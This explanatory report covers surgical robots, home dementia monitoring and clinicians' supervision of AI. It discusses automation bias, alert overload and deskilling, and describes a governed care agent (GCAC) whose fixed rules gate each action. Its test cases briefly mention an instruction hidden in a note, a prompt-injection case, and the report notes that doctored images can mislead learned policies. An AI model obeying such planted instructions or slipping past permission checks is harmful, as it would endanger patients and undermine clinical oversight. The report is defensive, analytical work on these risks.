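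Robots that learn their movements will probably do assistants' jobs first when they are used on patients. Krieger expects them to handle suction and hold tissue within a few years, well before they perform gallbladder surgery. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a low-cost arm to catch the loose thread after each stitch and pull it taut. Four policies succeeded in 50% to 75% of attempts on a silicone pad, and most failures came from misjudging the distance to the thread. The best policy did better when it worked with a surgeon, completing 92% of stitches, perhaps because a person can adjust to the robot. A missed thread delays the surgeon only briefly, so a failure rate that would be unacceptable for cutting can be acceptable for this task.

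### Bleeding, unusual anatomy and smoke

Organs outside the body do not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. SRT-H tested the robot with red dye added to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well. This is a useful test of whether a change of colour confuses the policy, but dye does not well up and hide an artery. Bleeding also calls for different actions, such as applying pressure or suction, and none of the 17 tasks includes them, so a robot with SRT-H's training could at best stop and call the surgeon.

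Despite SRT-H's perfect score, unusual anatomy is still a problem. When Hansen and colleagues prepared the training data, they excluded about 10% of the gallbladders, for reasons such as an artery that crossed the duct or had extra branches. A hospital cannot exclude such patients after the operation has begun. Swapping the duct and the artery might matter little, because SRT-H puts three clips on each tube and then cuts both. An extra branch is more dangerous, because the robot has no instruction for a third tube and might leave it open or clip the wrong one.

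Chen and colleagues have begun to test robot policies on unusual cases by having them cut tissue in gallbladders where the duct and artery had switched places or were not fully exposed. Adding surgical video to the training data improved performance in unfamiliar settings overall. A policy also needs to recognise when a case is too unusual to attempt, and a higher success rate does not show that it can.

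Smoke is a particular problem for a robot that relies on video, because cutting with electric current produces it just when the view matters most. Zhou and colleagues trained their camera system to detect and respond to smoke and dirt on the lens. A camera can wait or back away, but a robot halfway through a cut has to either stop or continue without a clear view of the tissue.

Deliberately altered inputs, such as doctored camera images, can also mislead learned policies.

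### Delay and handing back control

In the rabbit operations, each picture was about 55 milliseconds old when it reached the computer. The policy typically took another 24 milliseconds to choose a movement, and the arm took 85 more to begin responding. An instrument moving at the robot's top speed of 50 mm per second would travel about 8 mm during the combined delay. Yee and colleagues compensated by skipping the first one or two steps of each planned sequence, which were already out of date. This works when the delay is known and the tissue stays roughly where it was, but it can't compensate for a sudden movement. Remote control adds network delay, which the San Diego team is still working to reduce for longer distances.

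Human reaction time adds a longer delay. If a surgeon needs one second to notice a mistake and react, an instrument at top speed can travel 5 cm in that time. Slower movement gives the surgeon more time, which is why the SRT-H team accepted a slower robot.

Taking over is also more complicated than pressing a stop button. As with drug pumps, no single fallback state suits every case, and the right one may change within a task. If the instrument is moving through empty space, the robot can freeze. If the current is on, the robot has to switch it off first. If the jaws are holding an artery, letting go may start a bleed, but holding rigidly may tear the tissue when the patient breathes. The surgeon's hand controls will also no longer match the position of the instruments, so the software has to align the two before it responds to the surgeon's hands, or an instrument could jump.

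The transfer of control from the surgeon to the robot can also fail, as it did with the fourth rabbit. One of the robot's arms was near the limits of its joints when the surgeon handed over control, so a safety program stopped the robot before the policy could move anything. The surgeon finished the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues reasonably attribute the failure to the controller and not to the policy, but a hospital would still count it as a failure of the robot.

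In two of the three successful operations, two of the six measurements of the instruments' starting positions were outside the range in the demonstrations, and the policy still succeeded. No surgeon had to take over partway through any of those three operations or any of the eight SRT-H procedures, so neither study tested whether a surgeon can safely take control in the middle of a step.

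## AI assistance in the home

In the tests on pig gallbladders and live rabbits, someone stood ready to take over from the robot. At home, the person who would have to step in may be a daughter asleep half an hour away. Automated insulin delivery already treats patients at home, but most other AI for the home only monitors patients and sends messages. Many of these systems are for people with dementia, who often need help and may not ask for it.

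### How a home system learns a routine

A home system usually starts by recording the resident's ordinary routine. *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* (Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian platform with motion sensors, door sensors and a sleep sensor under the mattress. The software scores five everyday abilities: moving around, getting in and out of beds and chairs, hygiene, dressing and preparing meals. The first 21 days set the resident's baseline, and the software labels later scores expected, unexpected or very unexpected. If a score was out of range two days in a row, staff at the care provider phoned the resident or emailed the case manager.

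If the resident is already ill during the three weeks used to set a fixed baseline, illness will look normal afterwards. Updating the baseline continuously can hide a slow decline, because the baseline gradually shifts with it. Comparing each week with both last month and last year would catch more problems but produce more alerts.

Other systems learn the order in which events happen. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 48 studies, one of which modelled daily routines as Markov chains. A Markov chain gives the probability of each next step based only on the current one. Suppose a man who gets up at night goes into the hall 5% of the time, and from the hall goes on to the front door 2% of the time. The path from bed to front door has a probability of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If he gets up twice a night,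 he would take this path about once in 500 nights, so the software flags it. But rare events are often harmless, and the software would also flag a night he spent in an armchair because he had a cold.

The choice of sensor matters more at home than in hospital because nobody is there to put a wristband back on. Kadem and colleagues report that people with dementia wore their devices only 50% to 70% of the time in several studies. Radar works without the person's cooperation, but one home system recognised activities with 93% accuracy for the people it was trained on and 86% for new people. Simple motion sensors cannot distinguish between people who live together, but they can be informative when someone lives alone. Over 490 days, sensors in the home of a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease picked up some changes in routine that a nurse had not found in regular interviews.

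Stanford HAI's *Ambient Intelligence, Human Impact* (2025) describes eight apartments for older people in Yuma, Arizona, where a camera smaller than a sticky note sits on a living-room shelf. It records the residents' movements, behaviour and facial expressions, with their consent. Software looks for changes such as ten hours of television at a stretch, unsteady walking, or more frowning and hand-waving. Ehsan Adeli, who leads the project, wants to show these trends to doctors on a dashboard so they can detect cognitive decline earlier.

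In May 2025 the team was still working out whether the approach was feasible, and hoped to run a clinical trial later. A study of eight apartments can test whether the cameras work and whether residents tolerate them, but it is too small to test whether the cameras detect dementia early. Even if one resident in ten declined cognitively each year, the study would see only about one case a year. Heat could also confuse the results, because a resident in Yuma could watch ten hours of television in July just to stay out of the sun.

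### What the trials found

In the studies that *Telecaregiving for Dementia* reviews, most users found home monitoring worthwhile, and some carers said it gave them peace of mind. Randomised trials have been less encouraging.

*Remote activity monitoring for family caregivers of persons living with dementia* (Gaugler, Zmora and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomised 179 American carers to either a sensor system or monthly phone calls from researchers. The system learned the usual activity of the person with dementia and phoned or emailed the carer when something looked abnormal. Over 18 months it had no detectable effect on carers' depression, confidence or sense of burden.

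The same trial looked better for the people with dementia. *A Mixed-Methods, Randomized, Controlled Evaluation of Remote Activity Monitoring* (Gaugler, Rosebush and colleagues, 2022) reports lower odds of emergency department visits and less frequent falls with the sensors. But the result for falls was borderline (p = 0.05), and the researchers tested at least five outcomes. If the sensors had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one result that strong. The data also came from survey answers by the carers, who knew which group they were in.

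Two trials tested whether monitoring keeps people out of care homes. *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?* is the protocol for ATTILA, a British trial designed to follow 500 people with dementia for two years. The comparison group also received some technology, which *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* lists as an unmonitored smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, a key safe and, where needed, a pendant alarm. According to Kadem and colleagues, the fuller package did not help people live independently for longer than the basic one.

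Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues (2025) recruited 313 pairs of older patients and carers in Canada for *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay Home*. In Ontario, the risk of moving to a higher level of care within a year was 30% lower with monitoring, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 70% lower to 40% higher. In Nova Scotia, the hazard ratio was 1.1 (0.3 to 3.7). The trial had aimed for 480 pairs, and the pandemic cut data collection short, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

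Lu and colleagues randomised 195 older Australians in a trial of monitoring and analysed data from 130 of them. At six months, quality of life was 0.045 points higher with monitoring, about half the difference they had designed the trial to detect. At 12 months the difference was 0.031, which chance could explain. Depression and the ability to manage daily tasks did not differ between the groups at either point. The trial excluded people too cognitively impaired to give informed consent, so it provides little evidence about advanced dementia.

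Kadem and colleagues also cite a 71% reduction in falls with ambient sensors in nursing homes, where staff are on hand to respond. In the Canadian trial, alerts went to a relative instead, and clinicians heard about a problem only if the relative told them. These trials mostly tested simple sensors and alerts. Cameras and language models may detect more, but someone still has to be available to help.

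### A man leaves his bed at 3 a.m.

In a hypothetical case, an 81-year-old man with dementia lives alone. At 3:00 a.m. the sensor under his mattress registers an empty bed. A minute later a motion sensor in the hall triggers, and no further signals follow. He could be in the bathroom, asleep in a chair, or on the floor.

The length of time the system waits before alerting someone affects both the number of needless checks and how quickly he gets help. If he gets up twice a night, he makes 730 trips a year. Suppose 5% of his ordinary trips last longer than 10 minutes and 1% last longer than 20. A 10-minute limit would produce about 37 needless checks a year and a 20-minute limit about 7, but with the longer limit he could lie on the floor for an extra 10 minutes. If he has one real emergency a year, about one alert in eight is real even with the 20-minute limit.

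| Step | Cost of continuing when he is fine | Cost of stopping when he is not |
|---|---|---|
| 3:20: the bed is still empty | A voice check he did not need | He stays on the floor, or keeps walking |
| 3:21: a speaker asks if he is all right | The voice wakes or frightens him | He answers "fine" from the floor, and the alert closes |
| 3:23: the system phones his daughter | Another broken night for her | Nobody who knows him checks |
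| 3:30: a call goes to emergency services | Strangers enter at night, an ambulance is unavailable to others, and he may end up in hospital | Hours on the floor or outdoors |

Some help in the home costs almost nothing and requires no decision. *The TECH@HOME study, a technological intervention to reduce caregiver burden*, a trial protocol, describes a home kit that includes automatic lights, bed sensors and door sensors. Lighting the path to the bathroom may prevent a fall, regardless of any later analysis by the software.

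The voice check is the weakest step because it relies on the answer of a man with impaired judgement. He may not understand the question, or may say he is fine out of habit. The system may also mistake speech from the television for his reply. The system is therefore safer if it keeps the alert open until the bed sensor registers him again or someone has seen him.

If his daughter answers the phone, she can call him, look at a camera if there is one, or drive over. Zmora, Finlay and colleagues (2019) note in *Caregiver Responses to Remote Activity Monitor Alerts of Persons with Dementia* that alerts can be reassuring at one moment and highly stressful at another. After several false alarms, she may start to silence her phone at night, so the system needs a second contact to call if she doesn't answer within a set time.

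*Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies* (Serban, Horrocks and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used fixed rules to combine data from door, motion and mattress sensors in 94 British homes. Over 365 nights it raised 200 alerts, or about one per 170 nights in each home. The researchers confirmed 91.2% as someone going out, although 14.9% were routine outings. The person stayed out for an average of 2 hours 40 minutes, so an early alert leaves time to act. The paper doesn't report how many departures the system missed, which is what a relative would most want to know.

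Calling an ambulance for every unexplained absence would do harm too. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) cites a University College London report that lists delirium, lasting decline and higher mortality among the risks of hospital stays for people with dementia. If no one can reach the daughter, a trained operator who can hear the room and knows where the spare key is may be able to send a neighbour first. If the door is open and it is freezing outside, the operator should call the emergency services at once.

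### When no alert comes

On a quiet night, a daughter cannot tell whether her father is asleep or the system's hub has lost power. In the American trial, staff discovered after about a year that families often did not report malfunctions, so some may have been relying on a system that was not working. The researchers added a monthly call to check, but families who buy such a system may not get one.

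Designers can reduce this risk by having each sensor send a brief signal every few minutes, even when nothing happens. If the signals stop, the software reports a fault instead of assuming that the person is safe. The Canadian system sent its alerts over a mobile or broadband link, and only its cameras needed the home's internet. But the system still needed a working hub, and Lu and colleagues had to exclude people who were unwilling to leave their electricity on overnight.

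Residents can also overestimate how closely anyone is watching. *I had eyes on me to help me* is a study of trust in sensors among older adults with mild cognitive impairment. In the Australian trial, care staff aimed to check the data only on business days. A resident who fell on a Friday night and assumed someone would notice might have waited until Monday instead of pressing a pendant, which would have brought help sooner.

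### An agent that coordinates dementia care

Missed messages between services are a common problem in dementia care. Medda and Gong cite an American survey in which 57% of people whose care was split between several providers reported at least one coordination problem, and 18% reported an adverse event they attributed to poor coordination. Their design, Governed Closed-loop Agent Coordination (GCAC), is meant to track each concern until someone resolves it. A language model interprets the information and proposes a next step, software with fixed rules checks whether the step is allowed, and people make the consequential decisions.

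The system keeps four kinds of memory outside the model. The first stores past events. The second stores the current care plan and the person's preferences, approved contacts and consent. The third lists unfinished tasks, each with an owner and a deadline, and the fourth records what happened after each action. The model cannot edit the care plan or the consent record. Each accepted change gets a new version number, so a plan based on yesterday's consent fails if the person withdrew consent this morning.

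Permission depends on the kind of action.

| Class | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Record an event | Log a routine movement |
| A1 | Propose or explain | Suggest a review of changed sleep |
| A2 | Carry out a reversible step approved in advance | Give a reminder the person has agreed to |
| A3 | Act only after a named person approves | Share a summary or start a professional review |
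| A4 | Never act | Diagnose, change medication, restrain someone or deny a service |

Before any action, the fixed software computes

allowed(a) = C(a) × R(a) × P(a) × Q(a),

where each term is 1 or 0. C covers consent and purpose, R the roles of the people involved, P the action class and any approval it needs, and Q the quality of the data. A single zero blocks the action, however useful the model considers it. The action must also suit the current level of risk. Only then does the system rank the remaining options by expected benefit, minus penalties for possible harm, extra work and uncertainty.

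Medda and Gong consider a case in which a man's medication dispenser has no record of a scheduled dose. He may have missed the pill or taken it elsewhere, or the device may have failed. The agent checks for known absences and faults and, if nothing explains the gap, gives a reminder that the care plan allows. It cannot conclude that he missed the dose or tell him to take another. If a carer agrees to check, the task stays open, because the agreement does not establish what happened to the pill.

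The 3 a.m. case is harder to fit into the table. A spoken question could be class A2. Phoning the daughter would share information about him, and if that makes the call class A3, the agent must wait for approval from someone who is probably asleep. GCAC handles this with an emergency route that the model cannot change or downgrade, so safety in such cases depends largely on what the care service set up in advance.

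Medda and Gong tested GCAC on 18 scripted cases, including withdrawn consent, a duplicate alert, an unavailable service and an instruction hidden in a note. It handled all 18 correctly. A simple alarm rule handled two, and a planner without memory or permission checks handled one. When the researchers removed the permission checks from GCAC, it made five forbidden calls. Without the list of unfinished tasks, it lost track of all six tasks that should have stayed open.

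The test checked the software's logic and did not validate the system clinically. It used simulated tools and cases that contained no patient data. The proposed actions were written into the cases, so the test did not measure how well a language model interprets information. Medda and Gong derived the cases and the design from the same requirements, and the two weaker systems lacked features that many cases required. They acknowledge most of these limits and propose that, before any pilot with patients, the system should run without being allowed to act. Even good coordination may not keep people out of hospital. They cite a review that found, with high certainty, that case management did not reduce hospital admissions among people with dementia.

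### Dispensers and robots

A dispenser can log that a pill left its compartment but not that anyone swallowed it, whereas a robot could ask the person. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027), a review released in November 2026 ahead of publication, includes a robot that adapts its medication reminders to the person's replies. Like nearly all the robots in the review, it is not in routine use.

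The review covers 93 systems for care at a distance. Only four had reached sustained use, and all four leave any action to people. They monitor symptoms in cancer patients, heart failure, breathing after a lung transplant, and older people in assisted living who use wearable devices. The count of four may be too high, because the title of the paper on the assisted-living system describes the work as a pilot study. Of the 93 systems, 22 could propose, prepare or carry out an action, and none of those had got past a pilot.

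Sixteen of the systems included a robot. Nine of these could at least prepare an action, compared with 13 of the other 77 systems. No robot was in sustained use. One prototype is meant to act before the 3 a.m. alert. Bed sensors and a thermal sensor detect that someone is about to get up, a mobile robot talks to them, and a robot arm can hand them things. Another robot, tested in a real home, drives itself to places a person chooses so that a remote carer can look in and talk.

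ElliQ is the main deployed exception, and Ragusa and colleagues treat it separately from the 93. It is a companion robot for older adults that starts conversations and gives reminders. It is sold commercially and used in public programmes. Its makers present it as a consumer device, and it is not intended to detect or treat illness. Users can choose to share a weekly report with a clinician, who has to interpret it. Some people find its unprompted remarks intrusive.

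The review counts published papers, so it probably misses many ordinary dispensers and alarms already on sale. It also did not assess whether any system improves health. About a quarter of the papers described no form of oversight or gave too little detail to tell whether there was any, which is a poor basis for letting machines move around frail people at home.

### Consent when memory fades

Medda and Gong explain that in England and Wales, mental capacity depends on the particular decision and can fluctuate, so a diagnosis of dementia does not determine whether someone can agree to monitoring at home. A person with dementia might be able to decide who may see a camera feed but not how long to keep the recordings. He may also understand what a bed sensor does in March and have forgotten by November.

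The American trial shows one workable way to seek agreement from people with dementia. Those who scored at least 20 on a cognitive test agreed in writing, and those with lower scores agreed verbally. If someone had a legal representative, the representative also signed. Staff asked each person with dementia again every six months and removed the sensors if that person no longer wanted them.

Kadem and colleagues likewise argue that consent should be a continuing process. They warn that sensors built into a home make it easier to monitor people without their agreement, because the people being monitored don't have to do anything. Someone who dislikes a wristband can take it off, even if he can't explain why, but he can't do the same with a tiny camera on a shelf, and he may not remember that it is there. The residents in Yuma consented, but the project is designed to detect signs of the decline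 that could make their consent lapse.

Relatives sometimes misjudge what the person wants. Gaugler and colleagues cite research in which adult children overestimated how comfortable their mothers were with monitoring. A daughter who is available at 3 a.m. does not automatically have the right to see everything, and GCAC treats availability and authority as separate facts. A fair arrangement might alert her to an open door without letting her watch her father eat breakfast.

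A health service that buys sensors to cut hospital admissions has a reason to prefer fewer ambulance calls. Medda and Gong insist that such a target must never delay necessary treatment. Savings can also come from shifting work to relatives. If a care agency drops a night visit because the home now has sensors, a daughter may take over the night shift unpaid while the agency records lower costs. Medda and Gong therefore want trials to count professional and family time separately.

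### Care workers on camera

A resident's home is also a care worker's workplace. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops held in 2024, in which 18 home care aides and six nursing assistants discussed an imagined system of cameras, sensors, a voice assistant and an app for carers. The study therefore records workers' expectations of such a system rather than their experience of a real one. All 18 aides were Pacific Islanders, so other groups may have different concerns.

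Many of the aides feared for their jobs. One said that if the technology succeeded, the caregiver would disappear. Others expected fewer hours, or thought agencies using the system would charge more and lose clients to aides who worked privately for less. The nursing assistants were less worried because their patients needed so much hands-on help.

The aides also expected extra work in learning the system and explaining it to sceptical clients, and they expected to be blamed when it failed. One aide had already taken the blame for burning a client after pressing a button on an unfamiliar heated toilet.

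The care workers had mixed views on cameras. Some wanted recordings as evidence when clients hit, pinched or racially abused them, since families did not always believe them. They also feared that a family would see a short clip out of context and conclude they were neglecting someone. Kadem and colleagues cite a study in which care staff raised similar concerns about surveillance, which could affect morale and make it harder to recruit and keep workers.

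The participants' proposals were often practical:

- buttons to switch off a camera or mute its microphone;
- a sign that lights up when the family is watching;
- separate cameras for the client and the worker, with different privacy settings;
- a button to log what the worker has done, so that footage is not the only record;
- a reminder to the worker before the system alerts the family.

Some of these protections conflict with each other or with the client's interests. A mute button keeps an aide's phone calls private, but it could also hide an aide shouting at a client. One aide suggested fake cameras to make clients behave without recording anyone, which would protect aides by deceiving clients. Another liked the idea of sensors detecting when a client with diabetes secretly eats chocolate. That might prevent a dangerous rise in blood sugar, but a client who understands the risk may reasonably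 want to eat it in private.

Green and colleagues recommend matching alerts to each worker's training and authority. For instance, an alert about a change in a client's walking should also tell the aide whom to contact, so that she is not made responsible for a diagnosis just because she is in the room. They also argue that employers should pay workers for the time they spend operating the technology. The trials of home monitoring measured family carers' strain but did not include paid aides' workload among their main outcomes.

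## How clinicians supervise systems that act

Nearly every system described so far relies on a person to catch its mistakes, whether a nurse near the drug pump, a surgeon beside the robot or a daughter on the phone. That person can prevent harm only if she notices the error, understands it, has time to respond, and has the authority and means to stop the system.

If a nurse lowers the bed but not the blood pressure sensor, the sensor reads too low and the controller gives too much norepinephrine. The monitor soon shows a normal pressure, so the nurse has to notice that the infusion rate has risen and work out that the sensor is at the wrong height before the patient starts to bleed. She also has to be allowed to take the pump off automatic control and know how to do it. If she has a 90% chance of meeting each of these four conditions once she has met the ones before it, she prevents the harm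 only about 66% of the time.

Some nurses lack the authority to override software. In a 2024 union survey that Advisory Board (2024) describes, 40% of nurses at facilities where software predicts patients' outcomes and risks said they could not change its scores to reflect their own judgement. Nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and scores are often easier to ignore than a pump.

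Some clinicians have authority over a system but can't find the control they need. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* reports a test with 22 ICU nurses in a simulated unit. The nurses completed 90% of the tasks overall, but only 45% of them set the severity limit successfully, because the button was hard to see. They would probably do worse in a real emergency.

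### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can check an action before it happens, while it happens or afterwards.

| Form of supervision | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Infrequent actions that are hard to undo, such as starting a blood thinner | If requests are frequent, staff approve them out of habit |
| Watching, with the power to interrupt | Frequent small adjustments, such as a pump's rate | The watcher has to notice the problem unprompted |
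| Review afterwards | Actions that are easy to reverse, such as filing a document | The harm may already have happened |

Approval gives people the most control in principle, but it takes too long for fast systems such as the Lyon blood pressure controller.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards takes the least staff time, but it is a slow way to find rare errors. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, ten of them wrong, and a pharmacist checks 50 of them at random, she has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one error.

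A hospital can combine all three. For the pump, a doctor could approve the target pressure and a maximum rate, a nurse could watch the trend, and a pharmacist could review a sample of the week's infusions.

### How many rooms one nurse can watch

Suppose one nurse watches 20 rooms by video. Each room raises three alerts an hour, and each alert takes her two minutes to check. Her workload is

20 rooms × 3 alerts × 2 minutes = 120 minutes per hour,

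or two hours of work in every hour. She can check 30 of the 60 alerts, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour. If she takes them in order, an alert that arrives after the first hour waits another hour, which is useless for a patient who is climbing out of bed. In practice, she will probably start to glance at each alert for a few seconds or dismiss some unread, and the hospital's records may still show that a nurse reviewed every one.

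Having slightly less than an hour of work per hour is not enough either, because alerts sometimes arrive close together. If they arrive at random and the time to check them varies widely around an average t, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before she looks at an alert as

wait = t × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of her time that alerts take up. In this example, each room takes up 10% of it.

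| Rooms | Share of her time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 20 | 200% | Grows throughout the shift |

She could watch 20 rooms with an average wait of two minutes only if each room raised just one alert every 80 minutes. The table also applies only if she has no other work, which is rarely true of a bedside nurse.

If few alerts are correct (a low positive predictive value), staff find it harder to recognise the ones that matter. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, makes this complaint in IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. The article describes software that flagged a bowel movement as an emergency.

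### Automation bias

Even with enough time, people may check a machine's output too little before accepting it, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six.

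Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors did not affect scores on the three cases without them, they lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

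The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Other evidence suggests that bad advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy well below what they achieved without AI.

Showing the evidence behind an AI's answer helps, but it can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI helped them correct 110 of their 215 wrong answers, but they changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones.

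Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether the sources supported the AI's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and nobody randomised which answers appeared to have support, so a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been readier to see support for the AI's.

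Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, which is a much higher error rate than a hospital should accept.

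With a more accurate system, the total harm can be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where software could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This suggests the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show how they would respond to a wrong one.

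### When a human check lowers accuracy

Hospitals often require a clinician to check an AI's output, on the assumption that two opinions are better than one. Trials do not consistently support this assumption. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors using GPT-4 did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. Several of the same researchers then designed a version that compares its analysis with the doctor's and comments on the differences. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested it with 70 clinicians on written cases. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second. The AI alone averaged 87%, but its advantage over the clinicians who used it could easily be due to chance.

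Better design therefore seems to have removed most of the penalty, but adding a doctor still did not improve on the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another trial, on treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and again they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

Some arithmetic shows why a check can backfire. Let a be the share of the system's outputs that are right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Accuracy after her review is

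a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and the clinician reviewing its answers corrects half of its errors. If she also changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises to 90.5%. If she changes 10%, it falls to 86%. When a system is right 98% of the time, her review lowers accuracy unless she is at least 49 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one.

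This is a good argument against asking a busy doctor to re-judge every output, but a weak one for removing people altogether. The trials used written cases that already contained the relevant facts, whereas a nurse at the bedside can notice things the system may not have been told, such as a kinked catheter. Errors also differ in severity, and catching one tenfold overdose may be worth several needless corrections. A human check is most useful where the person has information that the system lacks, or where a mistake would be very hard to undo.

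The order in which the AI and the clinician give their opinions also affects both the AI's answers and the clinician's decisions. When Everett and colleagues' AI received the clinician's three initial diagnoses before giving its own, its answer included all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. Software meant to catch a doctor's mistakes should therefore generate its answer before it receives the doctor's. But clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who committed to an answer first, perhaps because the AI was usually right.

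### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

A person who relies on a system for long enough may become worse at the task and less able to spot errors or take over. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

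The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower.

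The study does not establish that the software caused the drop. It did not randomise endoscopists to use AI or not, and the second group of patients was slightly younger, included more men and had somewhat different reasons for the examination, although the reason was unknown for more than a third of all patients. It also compared autumn with a pandemic winter, when different people may have come for a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the risk of selection bias and confounding.

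The Hospitalist reports that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled endoscopists can be affected. But chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually good quarter tends to do worse in the next one. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

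A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) is compatible with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. However, the two studies measured different outcomes, and endoscopists could become worse at finding small adenomas without missing more of the larger polyps. The seven less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had the AI, but showed no clear benefit afterwards.

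Any effect in Poland may have been a change in attention more than a loss of skill. These endoscopists had practised for an average of 27.6 years, and three months is a short time to lose the ability to find polyps. One expert pointed out, in a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, that human oversight becomes a problem if experts put less effort into their own decisions once they have AI.

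### What nurses report

Nurses do much of the daily work of supervision. Wells and Park, writing for the AI Now Institute, describe this work through their fictional composite nurse, Susan. She is working a night she asked to have off because all week she could not find anyone able to override the scheduling software. She answers the remote nurse's fall alert, checks AI-written chart summaries and AI-generated orders for errors, and suggests corrections. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

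Wells and Park say that hospitals often give nurses untested tools with no guidance on who is responsible for errors. They drew on focus groups, a workshop, and industry and news sources. Their example of Susan, a composite nurse, can show the combined effect of several tools over one shift, but not how many nurses have shifts like hers.

Systems that watch patients can also record what staff do. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) covers nurses who give advice by phone at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider. Seven current and former nurses said managers routinely criticise those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, according to KVIA's republished version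 of the story, *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026).

To tell when a nurse has too many rooms, a hospital needs to know how long alerts wait and how long nurses spend on them. But if managers use the same data to discipline slow nurses, the nurses have a reason to click through alerts faster, which can undermine supervision.

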